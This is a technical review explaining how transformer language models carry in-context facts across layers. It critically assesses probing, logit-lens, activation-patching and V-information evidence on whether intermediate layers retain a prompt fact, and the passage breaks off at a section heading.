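# How Transformer Language Models Take In Facts from a Prompt, and Whether Intermediate Layers Retain Them

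## What it means for a model to take in and keep a fact from its prompt

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, and these stay fixed in ordinary use. The model can still use facts that appear only in its prompt, the text a user gives it. For example, given the prompt "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?", a competent model answers "Pepper", even though its training data contained nothing about this dog. Researchers call a fact like this an in-context fact, in contrast to stored knowledge, which the model can recall from its weights without the prompt stating it.

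A model's weights do not change while it reads a prompt, so a fact from the prompt can exist only in the model's activations, the temporary numbers the network computes as it processes a text. It is harder to say where in the activations the fact is, when it reaches the place that produces the answer, and whether the layers in between keep it. This is partly because these things are hard to measure, and partly because "keep" has several meanings, one of which almost every model satisfies trivially.

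### How "Pepper" gets from the prompt to the answer

The example comes from *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) and is short enough to follow through a whole network. Most current language models are transformers or close variants of them. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical tokeniser turns the Pepper prompt into fourteen: "My", "dog", "'s", "name", "is", "Pepper", a full stop, and the seven tokens of the question. The model computes a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position at each layer. The starting vector is the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. At this stage the vector at position six depends on the word "Pepper" but not on the words around it.

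Each layer then revises these vectors by addition. In a per-position notation close to that of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), the update is

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

$$a_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1}), \qquad m_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell}).$$

Here $i$ is the position and $\ell$ is the layer, numbered from 1 to $L$. The vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is $h_i^{\ell}$, and $h_i^0$ is the embedding. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention block, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its feed-forward block, which papers often call the MLP. The equations leave out normalisation, which rescales the vectors before each block. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on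 the internals of neural networks, explains that most of it can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

The running vector at one position is the residual stream. The term comes with a way of looking at transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If one writes out all the updates, the vector at any layer is a plain sum:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(a_i^k + m_i^k\right).$$

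So the embedding of "Pepper" is still a term in the sum at position six after the last layer. Information that a block has added persists unless a later block removes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some blocks do. They found neurons and attention heads whose output is roughly the negative of their input, which may free space in the residual stream. That space is limited, since halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

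Attention is the only operation in the update that moves information between positions. An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by a learned matrix to get a query $q_i$, and multiplies the vector at each position $j$ by two further matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

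$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head averages the values with these weights, applies one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. In effect it copies material from the positions whose keys best match the query. A feed-forward block has no access to other positions. It applies the same learned transformation to each vector on its own, and Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes how it can both combine what is already in the vector and add stored knowledge, such as the sport that goes with the name Michael Jordan.

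Suppose the model's reply so far is "Your dog's name is". The position of the last token is the answer position, because the next word must be the name. The model multiplies the final vector at this position by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. For "Pepper" to get the highest probability, information about Pepper must have moved from position six to the answer position.

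A single head could fetch "Pepper" if the key at position six marked that position as holding a dog's name. The bare embedding of "Pepper" has no such mark, so an earlier layer must have copied information about "dog" and "name" into position six. This takes at least two steps in different layers, or a longer route through the words in between. Elhage and colleagues fully worked out a small mechanism of this kind in a two-layer model with no feed-forward blocks. When the model reads the sequence A B C A B, a head in the first layer writes each token's identity into the position after it, so the vector at C includes information about B. A head in the second layer, working at the second B, matches B to that information and copies C forward as the prediction. Barez and colleagues caution that the mechanism is more complex in larger models, though the principle carries over.

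### Why later text cannot alter the states at the fact's own position

The sum in the attention formula stops at $i$ because of causal masking, which lets a position draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. Designers impose it because the model is trained to predict the next token, and that training would be pointless if the model already had access to the token.

Every vector at position six, in every layer, therefore depends only on "My dog's name is Pepper", and any text that follows leaves those vectors unchanged. The first "dog", at position two, comes before the name, so its residual stream can't contain the name in any layer. Only "Pepper" and the positions after it can hold the connection between the dog and its name. The second "dog", in the question, could in principle hold a copy.

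When a model generates text, the software stores the keys and values of every past token at every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Later positions read from this store, called the key-value cache. The cache holds no information beyond what is in the residual stream. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recomputed keys and values from the residual stream in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and in layers with ordinary attention the results matched the cached ones bit for bit. Each model generated the same 30 tokens with the cache as without it. Anyone looking for an in-context fact can therefore search only the residual stream.

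This narrows what "forgetting" can mean in a standard transformer. If a model names the dog correctly after one sentence and wrongly after fifty pages, the vectors at "Pepper" are the same in both cases, so the failure lies at later positions. The attention heads there may have given "Pepper" too little weight, or they may have copied the name, only for it to be lost in a later layer.

Several current systems are not standard in this respect. In 29 of the 34 layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B, attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. Once the fact is outside the window, its vectors are still intact, but later positions can't read them directly in those layers. Jumle points out that some blocks of the Qwen3.5 models use a design called Gated DeltaNet, which folds all past tokens into one running state that later text can overwrite. Qwen3.5 also has ordinary attention layers, so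 the model need not lose the fact. Finally, serving software sometimes discards old cache entries to save memory, and the fact's keys and values are then gone. Qasim and colleagues tested five such schemes on two small models. Even when the schemes kept three quarters of the context, at most 28% of the output tokens matched those of the full cache. Token matching is a harsh measure, since one changed token can alter everything after it, but the damage is clearly large.

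### Three senses of retention

A study that reports that a model "retains" a fact may be talking about any of three measurements.

A researcher may follow the fact's own position through the layers, keeping the text fixed and testing whether "Pepper", or preferably "Pepper is the dog's name", can still be read from $h_6^{\ell}$ as $\ell$ rises. Later text cannot affect this vector, but successive layers can make the name unreadable. The final vector at position six is used to predict the token after "Pepper", which is a full stop. Once later positions have stopped reading from position six, training does not reward the upper layers for preserving the name there.

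Another option is to follow the vector at the answer position through the layers. This vector starts as the embedding of "is" and contains nothing about any dog. The aim is to find the layer at which the name arrives and whether it then survives to the output. A low reading in an early layer means that the name has not arrived yet, not that it has been lost.

A study may also keep the fact fixed and extend the text, measuring at later and later positions. This is the closest of the three to the everyday sense of remembering, and the only one in which the length of the text matters.

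The measurements can easily disagree. A name might remain readable at its own position in every layer and still never reach the answer. A model might also answer correctly while its answer position holds the name only in the last few layers. On the Pepper prompt itself, Jumle found that two small models read the name from its own position, and did so in late layers. A statement such as "the middle layers lose the fact" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the position.

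### Why the fact must be somewhere at every layer

After any layer $\ell$, the rest of the network uses only the vectors at all positions and the fixed weights. Layer $\ell+1$ computes its output from these vectors, layer $\ell+2$ from that output, and so on up to the probabilities for the next token. The model's output is therefore a function of the full set $\{h_1^{\ell}, \dots, h_t^{\ell}\}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens. This result needs no experiment, and Qasim and colleagues state it as a formal proposition.

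If replacing "Pepper" with "Rocky" in the prompt changes the model's answer, the two prompts must produce different sets of vectors at every layer. If the sets were identical at any one layer, all later layers and the answer would be identical too. So when a model's answer depends on the fact, the positions together carry that fact at every layer.

Qasim and colleagues also ran the corresponding experiment. They gave a small model the question "What language is spoken in France?", replaced its residual stream at one layer with the one from "What is the capital of Australia?", and let the computation continue. The model answered "Canberra" whichever of its 30 layers they chose, with output probabilities exactly equal to those for the Australian question. A second model with 24 layers behaved the same way. Since the architecture guarantees this outcome, the experiment is a useful check on the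 software, but it doesn't indicate where in the set of vectors the answer was.

The argument does not show which positions hold the fact, and empirical work starts from that question. At the bottom of the network, the Pepper and Rocky prompts differ only at position six (assuming that each name is one token). At the top, only the vector at the answer position matters, because the model computes the next token from it. The fact therefore has to move from position six to the answer position, but the architecture does not fix the route. It could move directly or through intermediate words, in early or late layers, and several copies could exist at once.

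*Contrastive Projection* (2026) traces one such transfer in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. The information that moves is the food sense of "hot dog", a word meaning rather than a fact about anyone, but the movement is easy to see. The experiment replaced the vector at one position with its counterpart from a "cold dog" prompt and let the model finish the sentence. When the vector at "dog" was replaced in layer 2, the model described an animal "panting heavily". The same replacement in layer 20 made no difference, and the model described food that was "too spicy for the little girl". At the next word, "was", the effects were reversed. Replacing the vector in layer 2 preserved the food reading, while replacing it in layer 20 produced something "shivering in the cold". An attention head in layer 5 had copied the compound from "dog" to "was". A researcher who examined only the vectors at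 "dog" might have concluded that the model lost the meaning partway through its layers.

### Present, readable and used

It would be natural to define retention as the presence of information: a vector retains the fact if one could in principle work the fact out from it. For transformers this definition is close to empty. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for almost every setting of the weights, two different prompts never produce exactly the same final vector at the last position, and that training by gradient descent does not spoil this. They then took 100,000 prompts and compared the last-position vectors in about five billion pairs. No two coincided, in any model or layer they tested. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) treats each layer separately and reaches a similar result, except that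 a given layer may fail for every setting of the weights. (The embedding layer obviously does, since the last vector there reflects only the last token.)

Intuitively, the result holds because attention weights are never exactly zero, so every earlier token leaves a trace in the last position from the first layer on. That trace can be tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. If retaining a fact only requires that a trace of it be present, the answer position retains the dog's name almost immediately, as it does every other token in the prompt. But the next layer may not be able to use such a small difference. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a method fails to read something from a vector, missing information is not the reason.

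They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the vectors of one layer, which takes 28 seconds on average for a 20-token prompt in GPT-2 Small. The algorithm needs the vectors at all positions, however, and recovers the tokens one at a time from left to right. Recovering a prompt efficiently from the last vector alone remains an open problem.

That leaves two useful standards. A fact is readable if some simple procedure can extract it from a vector, and it is used if the model's output depends on it being there. A fact can meet either standard without meeting the other. Researchers in this field mostly rely on four tools, and each gives evidence about one standard or the other.

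A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. In the simplest form it computes $\hat{y} = g(W h_i^{\ell} + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters, $g$ converts scores into a prediction, and $\hat{y}$ might be the name of the dog. High accuracy on new prompts shows that a classifier of that kind can read the name from the vector. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the network uses it. A large probe can also learn to compute the answer itself, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control with random labels. A low score is only weak evidence that the name is absent, since a different probe might have found it. For facts given in the prompt, a probe can also succeed by reading the current token. At position six, a probe for the name can score perfectly just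 because the token there is "Pepper", even if the vector contains no link to the dog.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate vector, $W_U h_i^{\ell}$, and lists the tokens with the highest scores, as though the network had stopped at that layer. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from stored knowledge. On the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the token "Cape" enters the top ten at layer 39 of GPT2-XL, and "South" takes first place three layers later. The lens is good at showing when an answer takes shape, but it can miss a fact that is present in earlier layers, because vectors there may be organised quite differently from the final-layer vectors the output matrix is normally applied to. Like the probe, the lens only reads vectors, so a word it lists need not play any part in the model's later output.

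To find out what information the model uses, researchers have to intervene in its computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In the dog example, a researcher would run the Pepper prompt and save the model's vectors, run the Rocky prompt, and then run the Rocky prompt again with one vector replaced by its Pepper counterpart. If the answer changes from "Rocky" to "Pepper", that vector was enough to determine the name in that setting.

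A null result is harder to interpret. It often means that the information was encoded elsewhere, which is how *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, reads it, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other possibilities: several redundant circuits may do the same job, or the transplanted vector may not fit its new surroundings. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, add that a positive result may not hold once another component changes, and that patching one site at a time generally cannot test whether it does. For idealised linear connections between five sites, they proved that the method cannot detect 71.4% of the dimensions of the space of mechanisms they considered. They measured the problem directly in only one real circuit, in GPT-2 small, where it was slight: changing an earlier head altered a later head's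 effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. They call that result exploratory, so it offers only limited reassurance.

Attention knockout tests a path instead of a vector. The researcher zeroes the weight $A_{ij}$ from the answer position to "Pepper", usually across a window of neighbouring layers, and measures how far the score for "Pepper" drops. A large drop shows that the model was using that direct connection in those layers. No drop shows only that the model didn't need it, since the name may already have reached the answer position or may have come through a word in between. The method also requires a separate connection to cut. Gated DeltaNet blocks have none, so Jumle could run the knockout on an older Qwen model but not on Qwen3.5.

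## Trained probes: how much of a new fact can be read at each layer

Researchers can train a probe at every layer of a network to find the depth at which a new fact becomes readable. In *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. They asked directly whether intermediate layers retain a new fact, and concluded that these layers "gradually forget" it when irrelevant text follows. Llama 2 is now old and the study is mainly of historical interest, but its numbers are worth examining closely because they fit a different conclusion better.

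Ju and colleagues tested facts that the models had learned in training and one that they could not have learned there. For the learned facts, they chose 50 questions about popular subjects for which the model's stored answer was correct. They had ChatGPT write 100 passages supporting each fact and 100 contradicting it. One question asked for the occupation of Mike Flanagan, a film director, whom the false passages describe as a graphic designer. For the new fact, they generated four random ten-character passwords for "the president's laptop" and had ChatGPT write 100 passages about each.

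In both tests the model read a passage and then a fixed question. At every layer, Ju and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors of the question's tokens. For a known fact, the probes predicted whether the passage was true or false, and for the invented one, which of four passwords it contained. Since the question never changes, any information the probes find about the passage must have reached those vectors through attention.

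Ju and colleagues also checked that the passages influenced the answers. The chat versions of the models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each gave the right password 98.25% of the time. After reading a false passage about a known fact, they still gave their stored, true answer in 5% to 15% of cases. The researchers did most of their probing on the chat models because they judged the base models more likely to stick with stored answers. But at 70 billion parameters, the base model gave the stored answer less often than the chat model (12.2% of the time versus 14.5%).

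### Measuring readability in bits

Accuracy is a blunt score for a probe, since it treats a narrow guess and a near-certain one alike. Ju and colleagues used V-information instead, a measure that *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduced. It gives the number of bits that a chosen family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, can extract about a label $Y$ from a vector $h$:

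$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h),$$

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\big].$$

Here $f[h](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label when its input is $h$, and $\varnothing$ is an empty input, for which Ju and colleagues used a vector of zeros. The symbol $\inf$ means that each term uses the best predictor in the family, which in this study consisted of linear probes. So the first term is the uncertainty about the label without $h$, and the second is the uncertainty with $h$.

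Without the vector, the best predictor gives each of four equally likely passwords a probability of 0.25, so the uncertainty is $-\log_2 0.25 = 2$ bits. A probe that always puts 0.9 on the right password leaves $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits, so the V-information is about 1.85 bits. If the vector is useless, the best probe ignores it by setting its weights to zero, and the V-information is zero. Because this option is always available by definition, V-information is never negative.

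The estimated score can be negative because researchers fit a probe on some examples and score it on others. A probe that has fitted the quirks of its training examples may do worse on new ones than a probe that ignores the vector. Suppose the probe gives one password a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, and its top choice is right for 60 of 100 new passages. The remaining uncertainty is $0.6 \times 0.04 + 0.4 \times 6.64 \approx 2.68$ bits, so the score is $2 - 2.68 = -0.68$. The probe is right more than twice as often as chance, but its score is negative because confident mistakes carry a large penalty in the formula.

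Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, observed a milder form of this when they trained four language models for ten passes over a standard dataset of sentence pairs. By the tenth pass, V-information on the test set was at its lowest for every model, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. They add that estimates are more reliable with simple predictors and large datasets. Ju and colleagues used simple predictors, but their dataset was not large.

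To limit extreme values, Ju and colleagues added 0.01 before taking each logarithm. If they did so in both terms, the highest possible score is about 1.96 bits instead of 2 in the password test, and just under 1 bit in the true-or-false test.

### Upper layers, and which words come first

Averaged over the 50 known facts, V-information at the last token of the question rose with depth in all three model sizes. The two smaller models reached high values in relatively earlier layers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, V-information rose slowly and dipped in the last few layers.

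The score had to rise at some point, because the last token of the question starts from the same embedding in every prompt and only receives information about the passage in later layers. The curve therefore mainly shows where the rise happens, and it can't establish that upper layers are better at storing facts in general.

V-information changed differently across layers at other question tokens. Ju and colleagues separated the words that name the subject or the relation, such as "Mike" and "occupation", from the rest. V-information was clearly higher at the naming words in the lower layers. The gap narrowed with depth, and in the upper layers V-information was higher at the other tokens. On the Flanagan question, most tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model had high and stable V-information after layer 30. The password question produced a similar pattern, with lower V-information in the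 intermediate layers.

It makes sense that the naming words lead early, since "Mike" in the question repeats a word in the passage. An attention head that matches identical words can connect the two in early layers, while "What" has no such match. Ju and colleagues also say the information moves from the naming words to the other tokens, but their probes cannot show this, because the curves would look the same if the other tokens got the information directly from the passage in later layers. Telling these explanations apart would require an intervention, such as blocking attention from the other tokens to the naming words.

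### Why readability can rise when nothing new arrives

A curve can rise because information already present becomes easier to use, even if no new information flows in. Information as Claude Shannon defined it obeys the data processing inequality: no computation on a vector can increase what the vector contains about a label. V-information does not obey this rule. Ethayarajh and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted sentence contains as much information about its sentiment as the original, but a classifier that can't decrypt it can't use that information. Decrypting the sentence raises V-information without adding Shannon information, because processing can only make existing information more usable (*Data Checklist*, 2024).

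The same thing can happen inside a single layer. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a label that depends on whether they match. No linear probe can achieve a lower expected log loss than guessing 50/50, so the V-information is 0 bits. If a feed-forward block then multiplies the two coordinates and writes the product into a third, a linear probe can read the label from that coordinate. The V-information rises to 1 bit, although no other position has contributed information.

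A rise between two layers might therefore mean that attention has just brought in the password, or that a feed-forward block has made what attention brought in several layers earlier easier for the probe to read. A fall is also ambiguous, because the score measures only how accessible the password is to a linear probe, and the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that some trace of it is nearly always in the vector. Ju and colleagues probed the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks separately on the Flanagan question, which might have helped to distinguish the two explanations for a rise, but the attention readings were too erratic to settle much.

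### What happens when irrelevant text follows the password

The claim about forgetting rests on one further experiment. Ju and colleagues added zero to five irrelevant passages after the one containing the password, then asked the question and probed the question's last token. The table gives V-information in bits for the 70-billion-parameter chat model, which has 80 layers. Each score averages five neighbouring layers.

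| Irrelevant passages | Layers 25–29 | 30–34 | 35–39 | 40–44 | 45–49 | 50–54 | 75–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.75 | 1.78 | 1.87 | 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.39 | −0.37 | −0.27 | 1.11 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 0.85 |
| 3 | −0.44 | −0.56 | −0.53 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.51 | 0.61 |
| 4 | −0.13 | −0.24 | −0.38 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 1.24 | 0.72 |
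| 5 | −0.15 | −0.33 | −0.44 | 1.47 | 1.65 | 1.51 | 0.43 |

Adding a single irrelevant passage lowers the score at layers 35–39 from 1.08 bits to −0.11, but barely changes it at layers 45–49 (1.83 against 1.78). The models answered almost every question correctly throughout.

Most of the decline comes with the first passage of irrelevant text, although Ju and colleagues call it gradual. Averaged over layers 20 to 39, the score is 0.53 bits without irrelevant text and −0.02 with one passage. With two to five passages it is −0.37, −0.49, −0.24 and −0.34, but below zero a lower score means a more overconfident probe and is little evidence of how much of the password is left. In the upper half of the network, the average is 1.51 bits without irrelevant text and between 1.23 and 1.44 with it, and it does not fall steadily as passages are added. The strongest hint of a cumulative loss is in the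 last five layers, where the score drops from 0.95 to 0.43, but even there it is higher with four passages than with one.

Irrelevant text mainly changes the depth at which the password becomes readable. Without it, the average passes half a bit at layers 30–34. With any number of irrelevant passages from one to five, the average does so at layers 40–44. "Forget" is an odd word for this, because a probe five layers further up extracts at least 1.5 of the 1.96 possible bits.

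Ju and colleagues attribute the drop to interference. They argue that the model does not encode the irrelevant text "orthogonally", in directions separate from the password's, so the new text disturbs knowledge the model has already encoded. This interference cannot have changed the vectors at the password's tokens, because the irrelevant passages came after the password and causal masking stops later text from affecting earlier tokens. Only the states of the irrelevant passages and the question could differ.

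A weaker version is still possible. The last token of the question draws on everything before it, and irrelevant material that it copies in could overlap with the password there, making the two hard to separate with a linear probe. The stored fact would then be intact but hard to read, and the interference would have to clear up within about ten layers. A simpler explanation is that the last token has not yet fetched the password by layer 39. That would fit the 2026 results of He, Liu and colleagues. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* reports that a newer model, Qwen3-8B, extracts names from its prompt in the second half of its layers. The table can't be used to choose between these explanations because it covers only one position. The word "password" in the question might have carried the fact in readable form through layers 20 to 39.

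Ju and colleagues tested whether a token's position in the text, apart from the content before it, could distort the probes. Using the 7-billion-parameter model, they put zero to three line breaks between the passage and the question, kept the password fixed, and trained probes to tell how many line breaks there were. The probes scored close to chance, and Ju and colleagues concluded that position was harmless noise. This control is only partial, because three tokens shift the position far less than five whole passages do, and a probe's failure to count line breaks doesn't show that distance has no effect on reading a password. Neutral filler of the same length as the irrelevant passages would have been a better control.

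### How far to trust a probe's score

Even the size of the dip at layers 20 to 39 is uncertain, because the probes had so little data. They were trained on 320 of the 400 password passages and tested on the other 80. Each state in the 70-billion-parameter model has 8,192 numbers, and a linear probe with that many inputs can fit almost any labelling of 320 points, even a random one. High accuracy on the training passages was therefore almost guaranteed, so the size of the dip has to be estimated from the 80 test passages alone.

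With 80 test passages, one fully confident mistake lowers the score by about 0.08 bits. Eight such mistakes would account for the difference between 0.97 and 1.63 at layers 40–44, so the variation from row to row may well be noise. The negative scores are even harder to interpret. A probe that was always fully confident and right on 63% of the test passages would score about −0.53, the value for three passages at layers 35–39, but a much more cautious probe that guessed no better than chance could get the same score. Without accuracies for this experiment, there is no way to tell whether the password was partly readable in those layers or not readable at all.

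In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed what is now a standard defence against reading too much into a probe. They worked with ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and trained probes to read each word's part of speech from its vector. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which tag goes with each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

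The linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Because the second probe did nearly as well on random tags, its accuracy on real ones reveals little about ELMo. The linear probe's accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes word identity easier to read, which helps a probe to memorise.

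Ju and colleagues cite this work as a reason to prefer V-information to accuracy, and they used linear probes, the more selective kind. But V-information does not replace a control, since its estimate also depends on how well the probe fits a small sample. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes the kind of control that would have helped. It trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a given state would let the model solve a task. One of its controls shuffled the real labels among states from the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

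Shuffling the four passwords among Ju and colleagues' passages would have shown how far below zero a probe scores when there is nothing to find. If shuffled labels also gave scores around −0.4 at layers 35–39, one could conclude that the probes found no password there. If shuffled labels gave −2 instead, the real labels' score of −0.4 would suggest that the password was partly readable.

Control tasks have critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a language model to make the prediction and found that it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, although other evidence suggested the opposite. A word's vector contains the word's identity, which is enough to look up a fixed random tag, so success on the control task reflects both the probe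 and the vector. This objection largely does not apply to shuffled passwords, because they leave no rule to look up.

*Conditional probing* (2021) offers another way to correct comparisons between layers. It trains one probe on a baseline alone and another on the baseline together with a deeper layer, and the difference between their scores measures what the deeper layer adds. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), this method showed that deeper layers carried more information beyond the word embeddings than separate scores had suggested. A layer that scores lower than another may still add useful information, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the drop in Llama 2's last layers.

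### What the label stands for

It is also unclear what the probes were reading. For the known facts, a probe could use anything that regularly distinguishes true passages from false ones, such as vocabulary about film rather than graphic design, a more insistent tone, or a conflict with the model's stored knowledge. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that high probe scores often come from superficial cues in the context. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) studied a different setting, in which models write their own answers and a probe predicts whether they are correct. It found that ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes on hidden states.

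The password test is better controlled, because stored knowledge can't help and the passages differ mainly in the password. But it doesn't show that the vector links the password to the president's laptop, because the probe only had to identify which of four strings had appeared in the prompt. A stricter test would be to put two people's passwords in the same passage and ask for one of them. Also, all the evidence for forgetting comes from one invented fact, with four possible values and one question.

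Ju and colleagues also did not intervene in the model to test whether it used what the probes found. Probes can read information that a model does not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could read nesting depth from small transformers that process strings of brackets. Erasing the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the transformers' performance, but blocking attention to the most recent unclosed bracket made performance collapse. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues examined a probe for truthfulness. Intervening on the features most closely aligned with the probe's weights flipped the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases. The figure was 17.6% when they chose features by also considering how the model activated them.

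Probes can also score low where the model does use the information, which matters more for the claim about forgetting because that claim depends on low scores. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the positions of the objects, yet patching those positions changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes did well at the same positions, but patching them had no effect. Low probe scores at layers 20 to 39 of Llama 2 therefore don't rule out that those layers are essential for processing the password.

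### Probes on newer models

Later studies have mostly extended this work rather than repeated it. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest to it, and used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma. In one test, the prompt listed 100 key-value pairs of random identifiers and asked for the value for one key. In another, it contained 30 documents, one of them relevant to a question. At every layer, Lu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last token to predict the target's position in the prompt, such as which of the 100 pairs held it. They trained each probe ten times with different starting values, which makes their curves more reliable than those from a single run.

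In the test with pairs, probe accuracy rose until it was perfect at layer 13, and it took more layers to reach that level when the target was in the middle of the list. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the text after a fact degrades it. If it did, a target at the start of the list should have been harder to read, because 99 irrelevant pairs follow it, compared with about 50 for a target in the middle.

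The test with documents came closer to showing fading, since the probe's accuracy fell after its peak when the relevant document was in the middle. But the probe was reading the document's slot number, which the model may not need once it has found the answer. Lu and colleagues also found that the best probes were right more often than the models' own answers, and called this "know but don't tell". The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because naming one of 100 slots is much easier than copying out a 128-bit identifier. They acknowledge that knowing where a fact is differs from being able to cite it. In tests with 35 to 50 documents, they found that models answered correctly less often when the probe's accuracy peaked at a later layer. This would fit the model having too few layers left when it finds its target late, but it is only a correlation.

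Other studies also found a rise towards the upper layers. *Exploring Layer Activation Dynamic of CoT via Knowledge Probe* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied four newer models on mathematics and physics problems, and found that information about a problem's keywords gathers at the final token in later layers. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computed V-information with the logit lens instead of trained probes. It found that V-information rose and then levelled off or fell in the deeper layers of several models.

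In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) studied larger and more recent models: Gemma 3 27B, a Llama 4 model and Qwen3-Next-80B. They projected the state of the last prompt token onto two dimensions and compared prompts with different documents, rather than training probes to read off the fact. Adding three irrelevant documents to a relevant one left the final-layer state close to its position with the relevant document alone. On trivia questions that Gemma could not answer unaided, accuracy fell only from 65.2% with the relevant document alone to 60.2% with three random ones added. But Yeh and Li shuffled the documents, so the irrelevant text did not always come after the fact.

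In the Llama model, states for prompts with a relevant document started far from those for prompts with no document, moved towards them after layer 35, and were near them by layer 46. Yeh and Li conclude that later layers increasingly favour stored knowledge over the document, but this is doubtful given their accuracy figures. Gemma, by definition, got none of the hard questions right without a document, yet it got about two thirds right with one, even though its final states moved only a little in the projection. The two-dimensional projection evidently misses much of what determines the answer, so a small movement in it is weak evidence that the document's influence has faded.

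## Trained probes: facts that change and word meanings defined in the prompt

In the prompts that Ju and colleagues wrote, the password to the president's laptop never changes. Facts in most text are less static. In a story, a key may move from a chest to somebody's pocket, and a later question may be about the key or the chest. A model could keep a running record, with some set of vectors describing the current state of everything mentioned after each sentence. Or it could leave each sentence's information where it is and work out the state of the chest only when a question about it arrives. Probes can help distinguish these possibilities, but the answer depends heavily on which positions they read.

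### Reading states and facts at the words that name things

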